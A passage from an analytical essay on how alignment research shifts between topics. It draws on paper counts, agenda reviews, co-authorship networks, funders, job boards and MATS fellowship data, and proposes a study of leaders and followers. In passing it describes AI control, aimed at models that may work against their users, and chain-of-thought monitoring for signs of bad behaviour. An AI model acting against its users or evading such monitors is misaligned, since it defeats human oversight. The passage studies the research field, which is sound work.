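| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 11.7% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17.2% |

Between 2021 and 2025, the number of interpretability papers grew 9.5 times, while the number of safety papers grew 10.9 times, so interpretability's share of the field fell slightly. Someone who looked only at the interpretability papers could mistake their growth for a rush into the topic. The same figures would result if nobody switched to interpretability and newcomers chose topics in roughly the same proportions as existing researchers.

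Interpretability's share of the field fell until 2024. In 2025 interpretability grew 2.6 times while the field grew 1.7 times, even though DeepMind's team published negative results that March on SAEs, the most popular interpretability method.

This doesn't show that researchers ignored the results. Many papers from 2025 began as projects in 2024. The search also counts papers on SAEs and probing together, so a researcher who switched from SAEs to linear probes, the most obvious response to DeepMind's test, would have stayed in the same column. It also counts a paper that criticizes SAEs the same as one that improves them.

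The percentages are not true shares, because neither search contains all the papers in the other. A paper on SAEs that uses none of the safety phrases counts as an interpretability paper but not as a safety paper. If 50% of the interpretability papers were also in the safety count in 2021 and 80% were in 2025, interpretability's true share would have risen from 9.8% to 13.8%. If the overlap had instead fallen from 80% to 50%, the share would have fallen from 15.7% to 8.6%. The compiler would have to match the two lists paper by paper to find out which case is closer to the truth.

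Both searches also depend on the words authors choose. If computer scientists who had always worked on reliable software started using "AI safety" in their abstracts, the field would seem to grow even though nobody had changed what they worked on.

### Topics that change their names

The compiler of the events table sorts research directions into three groups. The rising ones include interpretability, evaluations (tests of what AI models can and will do) and AI control, which aims to get useful work safely from models that may be working against their users. Others, such as agent foundations, have faded. The third group was so successful that the rest of AI research absorbed it.

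Reward modelling belongs to this last group. It means training a system to predict which outputs people prefer, then using the predictions as a reward when training another model. Its last entry in the table is from 2017, but it later became part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train commercial chatbots. The number of arXiv papers on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The topic disappeared from discussions of safety because the whole industry had adopted it, not because researchers had responded to a negative result or followed one another to other topics.

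The figure of 1,777 comes from a search that the compiler widened to include newer methods. One of these, direct preference optimisation, dates from 2023, so searching for its name adds no papers from 2021. This makes the curve steeper even though the compiler applied the same search to every year. MIRI published its agent foundations agenda in 2014, but the subject barely appears in the paper counts before 2024 because few authors used the phrase.

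Names also change in the most detailed lists of alignment research, a series of annual reviews in which a small team describes each active agenda and guesses how many people work on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) replaced the label "prosaic alignment", which covers RLHF and similar training methods, with "iterative alignment". It also listed an Anthropic agenda, "externalised reasoning oversight", as having no public output that year. That agenda involved making a model reason in writing and checking the text for signs of bad behaviour. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists very similar work as "chain of thought monitoring", with 17 outputs. A program that matched agendas by name would count this as one agenda ending and another starting.

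The 2025 edition also reorganised the whole list, replacing its main division between controlling models and understanding them with one between methods that look inside a model and methods that don't. The reviewers described the new agendas as "less charisma-based", meaning that they grouped work more by type of solution than by the people associated with it. This affects any attempt to detect leaders, because when a well-known researcher changes methods, a list organised around methods will show them leaving one agenda and joining another, while a list organised around people will show a stable agenda. *Methodology*, the reviewers' account of their procedure, describes the categories as specific to that year.

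People also categorize the same work differently. In *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put RLHF under value learning. The events table lists value learning as a separate direction that had gone quiet by 2021. Whether value learning was dormant therefore depends on whether it includes RLHF, one of the most widely used techniques in AI.

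### Looking harder

The 2025 review links to about 800 papers and posts, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers explained, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimated the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360. The other 440 must have come from more thorough searching, unless each researcher also published much more. By comparison, the arXiv count of safety papers grew 74% between 2024 and 2025.

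The 2025 review lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, up from about 17 in the 2024 edition, so the number more than doubled in the year of DeepMind's negative results. But sparse coding's share of all links hardly changed, going from about 5.7% to 5.5%. The reviewers' estimate of full-time staff rose from 10–50 to 50–100. These ranges are too wide to measure growth precisely, but they don't suggest that many people left.

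Not all 44 outputs support the method. They include a paper in which Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for SAEs, and another reporting that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, a problem also in the review's list of critiques. A paper can also appear under more than one agenda, so adding up the agendas' totals would count some work twice. For example, a paper on crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that compare two models, counts towards both sparse coding and "model diffing".

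Even the guesses about staff numbers can make an area seem to have shrunk sharply when it hasn't. The 2024 review estimated that more than 1,000 people worked on iterative alignment, and the 2025 review estimated more than 500. Both figures are lower limits, so the true number could have been 1,200 in each year.

The reviewers used language models to filter and sort thousands of links, then checked the results by hand. They found that the models had systematically missed some work, and other mistakes got through. In a comment on the 2025 review, a reader from the company AE Studio pointed out that three of the listed papers had made-up titles, although the links led to real work, and that a listed critique didn't seem to exist. One such error hardly affects a total, but anyone who sorts papers by title would misclassify these.

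### Lists of dead agendas

Each review ends with a "graveyard" of work that the reviewers know to be inactive. Nearly all the entries in the 2024 list are organisations or teams rather than ideas. They include the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford research centre that closed that April), MIRI's agent foundations team, OpenAI's Superalignment team and the Krueger Lab at Cambridge. The reviewers give no reasons for the closures, and they note that some of MIRI's researchers still work on alignment elsewhere.

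Even people who knew the field confused a team with its ideas. The graveyard listed only the name of the Superalignment team, so a reader asked whether the team itself had closed too. A reviewer replied that the work was continuing elsewhere, and the reader agreed that the agenda was still active.

Measured turnover also depends on how finely one divides the field. One of the reviewers wrote in 2023 that the active agendas had changed completely in five years, if one ignored very broad headings. Moving from SAEs to neurons is a change of method to the people involved, but both belong to interpretability. A study that used only the broad heading would therefore record no change where narrower headings would show a complete replacement.

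### Newcomers, other venues and private work

A topic's share of a field can also fall because newcomers choose other topics. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 20 of them study SAEs. A year later, those 20 still study SAEs, but only 10 of the 100 people who have since joined do. The share has fallen from 20% to 15%, even though the number of people studying SAEs has grown by half. To explain the drop, we would need to know why newcomers chose SAEs less often than the established researchers did.

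People may also continue the same work but publish it elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical research mostly appeared on the Alignment Forum, while applied research mostly appeared on arXiv. Someone who tracked only one of these sites would miss most of the other kind of work. A new site can also make a field's growth look larger than it was. The team's count rose from fewer than 20 texts a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022, but the Alignment Forum didn't open until 2018, so the count may have missed earlier discussions on other sites.

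As alignment became more widely accepted, more of its researchers worked outside these forums. The 2024 reviewers searched conferences for papers by people who never post on LessWrong, but still called academic work hard to find. A decline in forum posts on a topic could therefore mean that the topic had become respectable enough for conferences. One can also count conference papers by organisation.

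A count of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which shares many readers with LessWrong, shows how much the choice of venue matters. The forum grew rapidly, but its mix of subjects stayed much the same from 2016 on, with only a modest rise in posts about AI. One commenter pointed out that most discussion of AI safety took place elsewhere. Another noted that many posts would have fitted both "catastrophic risks" and "long-term risks", which the analyst had counted separately, and that moving the boundary could change the totals.

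Some work never appears in public. MIRI's private programme employed researchers for years and published nothing, so paper counts show neither its start nor its failure. The annual reviews use only public information, which the reviewers say makes them inaccurate by an unknown amount. The reviews leave out privately shared documents and chat groups, where researchers may discuss giving up a project long before they write about it, if they ever do. The 2025 edition lists several organisations separately because they were active but had published nothing on the agenda in question.

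### What the counts can show

These datasets suggest that alignment changed direction mainly by growing. On LessWrong, AI posts multiplied while posts on most other subjects held steady. Foundations and strategy had about as many recorded events in the latest period as in the earliest. Similarly, after star researchers in the life sciences died, most of the growth in their subfields came from newcomers.

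If this is right, whether alignment researchers are updating on evidence or herding depends largely on how newcomers pick a topic. Newcomers have the least evidence of their own and good reasons to follow a mentor, so a popular topic could grow mostly through deference even if no established researcher ever copied anyone. It could also grow because newcomers read the evidence and agreed with it, and the number of papers would be the same in either case.

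Counts are more useful for checking whether researchers have left a topic at all. For SAEs, they make a mass departure during 2025 unlikely, but they can't rule out a gradual one that began late in the year.

None of these analyses compares changes in topics with the dates of negative results, and nobody seems to have published one that does. Yearly totals are too coarse for this comparison. The LessWrong staff counted posts by month, but their subjects, such as "AI", are too broad.

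A first attempt could use the dataset released by Kirchner and colleagues, which runs to June 2022, about a year and a half after Barnes and Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate. Someone could count the posts on debate in each month before and after that description and compare them with posts on other ways of supervising AI. The monthly counts would be small, so chance would be a serious problem. A topic that averages four posts a month will have one or none in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year, even if nothing has changed. Combining months would help, but it would also make any change harder to date.

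Following authors instead of posts would be better still. The dataset includes names, so an analyst could check whether people who wrote about debate before the announcement later stopped, carried on, or began writing about how to fix debate. Those who worked on a fix would have responded to the evidence most directly, but a simple count of posts would not distinguish them from people who had never heard of it.

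## Citations, co-authorship, funding and hiring in alignment

Counts of posts and papers can't show whether alignment groups change direction separately or together. Records of co-authorship, funding and hiring are better evidence, although a shared funder or employer can also make groups agree.

### A field filling up with outsiders

In 2026 researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety and sorted those into 17 topics. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of the total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), and the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

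From 2020 to 2022 the largest topic was adversarial robustness, making models hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. Interpretability overtook it in 2023 and has the most papers over the whole period, 657, followed by alignment training with 457. AI control and agent foundations, which alignment researchers discuss often, have only 9 and 27 papers, so these conferences are a poor place to look for a shift in either.

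The team also searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for safety organisations, training programmes and funders from a list it had drawn up. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve, 150 (16%) had such a tie. Five of the nine from 2019 (56%) had one, but nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage (the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 86%). All the earlier years together make a better baseline. About 600 of some 2,300 papers had a tie overall, which leaves about 450 of the 1,350 from before 2026, or one in three, so the share has roughly halved.

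The list may omit new organisations, and the team estimates that its search missed about 10% of affiliations. But this would explain the whole fall only if the search had missed more than half of the ties in 2026 and caught nearly all the earlier ones.

### Independent evidence or later followers?

About 800 safety papers in 2026 had no known tie to the organisations and funders on the list. If these papers reached the same conclusions as the alignment organisations, that would be weaker independent support than it might seem, because most of their authors arrived after the subject had become popular. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, about when projects begun after the release of ChatGPT would have started to appear, so a shared reaction to ChatGPT could explain much of the growth.

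If a newcomer takes up SAEs because Anthropic did, her choice adds nothing to the case for studying them. But if she then tests SAEs on a problem of her own and they fail, that result is evidence regardless of why she chose the topic. Researchers who joined a topic by following others can therefore still produce the evidence that leads the field to drop it.

Their results may also overlap, since many groups use the same open models and tools. By the formula for effective groups, 800 papers whose errors had an average correlation of only 0.05 would count as about 20 independent ones.

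The team suggests checking whether papers from safety organisations and papers by independent researchers cite each other. A newcomer who reached interpretability from another subject, and mostly cites that subject, probably came to it on her own. If she mostly cites Anthropic and DeepMind, they probably influenced her, although their evidence may have been what persuaded her. Counting only lead authors understates how involved companies are. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had authors on 107.

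### Who writes with whom

*What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works and checking their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Two people are linked if they wrote a paper together, and the strength of the link is 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors on that paper.

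More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected co-authorship network. Authors with several affiliations, often people who moved between universities and companies in mid-career, connect much of it. They make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those who most often appear on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than leading universities, because more of their collaboration was internal.

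Alignment may have more than one independent group even though this network is so connected. If Ann has written with Bob and Bob with Carol, Ann and Carol are connected even if they have never met. The rule for counting groups merges those that share an author on the question at issue, while these links cover every safety question over a decade. Large papers also create many links. The weighting reduces their influence without removing it, since each author's links from a paper with *n* authors add up to √(*n* − 1), which is 2 for five authors and 10 for 101.

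The sample affects the result too. One reader pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. If fellows list their universities as their affiliation, universities will look more central than they are. The students agreed this was possible and planned to compare their map with a larger set of papers.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, did a much larger study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to pick 6,442 papers out of 102,329 from twelve conferences. They then labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords their papers matched, and mapped the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay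 within one community.

The overall figure of 83.1% is higher than the figure for either community alone, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a collaboration between the two communities counts against both of them but only once in the total. For every 100 links between two safety authors, there would be about 36 between the communities and 77 between two ethics authors, and 177 out of 213 is 83.1%. This calculation works only if it excludes every link to a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51% of the network. The separation is therefore between specialists, who are slightly under half of the authors.

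Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities. When they randomly shuffled the community labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the network having a few hubs, regardless of community. The divide shows more clearly in the share of safety–ethics pairs connected by chains of up to five links, which is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

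These findings suggest that if safety specialists and ethics specialists both rejected a method, that would be stronger evidence against it than if two safety teams with a common author did. The findings don't measure whether alignment groups are independent of one another.

Neither map uses citations. The PhD students considered them but found them more ambiguous than co-authorship, and saw no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. But citations have an advantage for detecting followers, because they point from the later work to the earlier.

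### Funding as a signal and a cause

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. That makes Coefficient a minor presence in the whole set, at about 5%, but it supported about a fifth of the papers with a tie to the listed organisations and funders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. (It is also the news site's main funder.)

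A grant is some evidence that a topic is promising, because the people who award it have read proposals and perhaps know of unpublished results. It also pays for work that other researchers then see. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol all take up a topic because one funder offered them money for it, and the funder's judgement is right two times in three. Together, their moves support the topic at odds of 2 to 1, because they all rest on the funder's one judgement. Dora, who doesn't know about the funder, mistakes them for three separate judgements of the same quality and puts the odds at 8 to 1.

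Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". The academic researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a similar point jokingly in 2024: "Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If grants drove the surge, interpretability papers should credit safety funders more often than other safety papers do, and groups with grants should have taken up the topic before groups without them. The conference data would allow both comparisons, but the published summary doesn't break funding down by topic.

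### What job advertisements measure

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours runs the best-known job board for AI safety. The board listed an average of 63 AI-related jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of the board's AI safety and security listings. The board tags jobs by skill, so Zurek could report that 43% called for research skills but not how many were in interpretability or debate. The board also split strategy and operations into separate tags in mid-2024.

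The listings on the 80,000 Hours job board depend on its curators' beliefs as well as employers' plans. In July 2026 the board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Its manager explained in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that recent AI models had improved faster than expected, which made work on advanced AI seem more urgent. AI's share of the listings could therefore rise even if employers advertised no more AI jobs.

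Job titles are no more reliable. Someone who built a separate tracker reported rapid growth in jobs testing models for dangerous behaviour, without giving counts, and warned that employers were dropping "AI safety" from job titles. A search for that phrase could therefore show a decline even while the number of safety jobs was growing.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 70 technical organisations, with a founding year and one topic for each. Six of the 15 founded in 2024 work on interpretability, but none of the five founded by September 2025 do. This is weak evidence of a response to the negative results on sparse autoencoders, because if the 2024 proportion had continued, five new organisations would include no interpretability group about 8% of the time by chance. Giving each organisation a single topic also makes the data crude. All 40 of Anthropic's listed safety staff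 count as interpretability, while DeepMind's interpretability team is counted in a miscellaneous category.

Nobody seems to have published data that tracks alignment jobs or calls for proposals by research topic over time. A useful dataset would cover the same employers and funders every month. For each job, it would record the date, the topic described in the full advertisement, who funds the position, and whether it is new or a replacement. For each call, it would record the topics, the money on offer and the number of applications on each topic. One person or program should label all the years together, so that a change in labeling isn't mistaken for a change in what the field works on.

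Even a perfect record of job advertisements would show changes of mind late. An organisation that loses faith in a method in March may have to finish a grant and wait for its next budget before advertising for something else. Jobs on a topic can also multiply or vanish while everyone's opinion of it stays the same, because hiring depends on money. A rich employer can hire for its third-favourite topic, while a poor one may be unable to hire even for its favourite.

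Hiring can also create the agreement it seems to reflect. Students see many jobs in one area and learn the skills for it. Employers then find plenty of qualified applicants and expand the area further. Commenters on a MATS report saw something similar among MATS scholars, who preferred Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI as employers. One suspected that they both wanted those jobs because of the research and chose the research because it led to those jobs.

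### MATS and the supply of newcomers

Research topics appear in fellowships before they appear in jobs, and the MATS fellowship has published figures for several cohorts. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), its staff compared their cohorts of about 60 scholars with an estimated 500 technical researchers in the whole field. They worried that supporting too much of one kind of research might unintentionally steer the field.

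| Cohort | What MATS counted | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | about 20% (mechanistic only) | about 33% | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | Scholars' research | 44% | 18% | 17% |
| Summer 2024 | Planned research | 35% | 17% | 27% |
| Summer 2026 | Mentors' streams | 8 of 34 | 11 of 34 | 13 of 34 |

The rows aren't comparable. Even within winter 2023–24, Drew and colleagues report that interpretability was 44% of scholars' research but 52% of presentations, and that mechanistic interpretability was 37% of talks. The 2023 figures come from *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* and the 2026 ones from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, which counts one stream under two topics. The 2026 count also leaves out Neel Nanda, who selects scholars separately. Nanda mentored 10 of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24, more than a third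 of those working on interpretability. Without those 10, interpretability's share of that cohort would have been about 34%.

MATS planned to cut back on interpretability in summer 2024, almost a year before DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). MATS staff thought interpretability was over-represented and wanted more work on evaluations, oversight and control. Attributing a drop in new interpretability researchers in 2025 to DeepMind's results would overlook this earlier decision.

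MATS expected to have places for 80 scholars in winter 2024–25, but the 87 people who applied to be mentors asked for 223 in total. *MATS Mentor Selection* (Filan and Kidd) describes how 12 advisers, some from grantmaking organisations, rated the applicants. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and chose some with lower scores to keep the research varied. It accepted relatively few interpretability researchers. A small panel's opinions can therefore influence what dozens of newcomers first research. Funders also influence the mix, since their enthusiasm for the mentors partly determines how many scholars MATS can afford.

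Applications are a better guide to what newcomers want. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to the 8 interpretability streams and 627 to the 13 streams on control and oversight. People could apply to both groups, but more than a year after DeepMind's post, interest in interpretability had clearly not collapsed.

### The same assistant in every laboratory

Many alignment researchers now use AI assistants to write code, suggest experiments and criticise ideas. One alignment writer argues that this pushes them towards the same work. If an assistant favours one hypothesis, everyone who consults it may start from that hypothesis. Researchers may also neglect work the assistant does badly, because doing it by hand makes them look slow. The writer calls this a kind of forced information cascade with the model at its centre.

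A software assistant that advises many researchers could plausibly lead them to make similar choices. This is not a cascade as economists use the term, because the researchers don't have to see one another's choices. They could work in separate rooms and still choose alike, because the assistant is a common cause, like a shared textbook.

The writer offers no measurements, and assistants could also have the opposite effect by making experiments easier to run, which would help researchers recheck a famous result or try an unfashionable idea. Researchers could test this when new models are released. If one company's new assistant recommends different methods from its predecessor, its users' projects should shift towards those methods, while the projects of people using other assistants should not. Researchers would have to record which assistant they used, and few papers do so in enough detail.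 It would also help to separate the effect of an assistant's advice from the effect of its abilities, since researchers may switch to work that has become easier without changing their beliefs.

### A lead-and-lag study

A study of who moves first could use mostly existing data. The conference classification and its code are public, but the labels would need to be narrower, because a move from SAEs to linear probes stays within interpretability. Preprints and forum posts would supply earlier dates, and the table of 323 events in AI safety could help date outside shocks. Co-authorship and MATS's records of mentors and scholars would show ties between people. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* describes a tracker of alumni publications with 584 entries, which the analyst would probably have to request. Acknowledgements and calls for proposals would show who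 funded the work.

The analyst should choose the leaders by a fixed rule before looking at who moved. For each topic, the rule could select the two people who had mentored the most scholars and the team with the most-cited paper by the end of 2023. For SAEs, these would probably be Nanda and Anthropic's interpretability team. The list should also include Coefficient and MATS, since their decisions as institutions might matter as much. As a comparison, the study needs some equally productive researchers with few students, whose moves should have less effect if influence comes from mentoring.

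For each leader's move, let *S*(*k*) be the share of researchers who switch in the same direction *k* quarters later. The quantity of interest is

D(k) = S_tied(k) − S_untied(k),

where the two groups have similar earlier work and similar exposure to the evidence, such as having trained an SAE themselves. If people follow the leader, D should be near zero before the move and positive after it. If it is already positive before, the leader may have been following them, or they may all have heard the same news early. The departure model can then adjust for expiring grants and other influences.

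| Result | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|
| Researchers with the same exposure leave at the same rate after a negative result, whatever their ties | Independent updating |
| Tied researchers follow the leader, even when the leader moved for reasons unrelated to the evidence | Deference |
| Departures increase with the number of earlier departures people could see, whoever left | Cascade |
| Several topics shift after a funding decision or model release, most of all among the groups it affected | Common shock |
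| Users of one assistant converge after it changes, whatever their ties | Shared tools |

If 10% of researchers without ties and 20% of those with ties switch within a year, a study needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if most of the researchers with ties had the same mentor, because their decisions wouldn't be independent. Interpretability may have enough people for this, but control and agent foundations almost certainly don't.

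MATS applicants would provide a better main test than DeepMind's post on SAEs, which announced the evidence and the decision together. Many people probably applied to both interpretability and control streams, and some received an offer from only one. If those people's topics two years later mostly match the stream that accepted them, their mentors, or the skills they learned there, had more influence than their original interests. Interpretability mentors favoured applicants who were good at mathematics, so the comparison would have to match applicants on their scores, which MATS already has.
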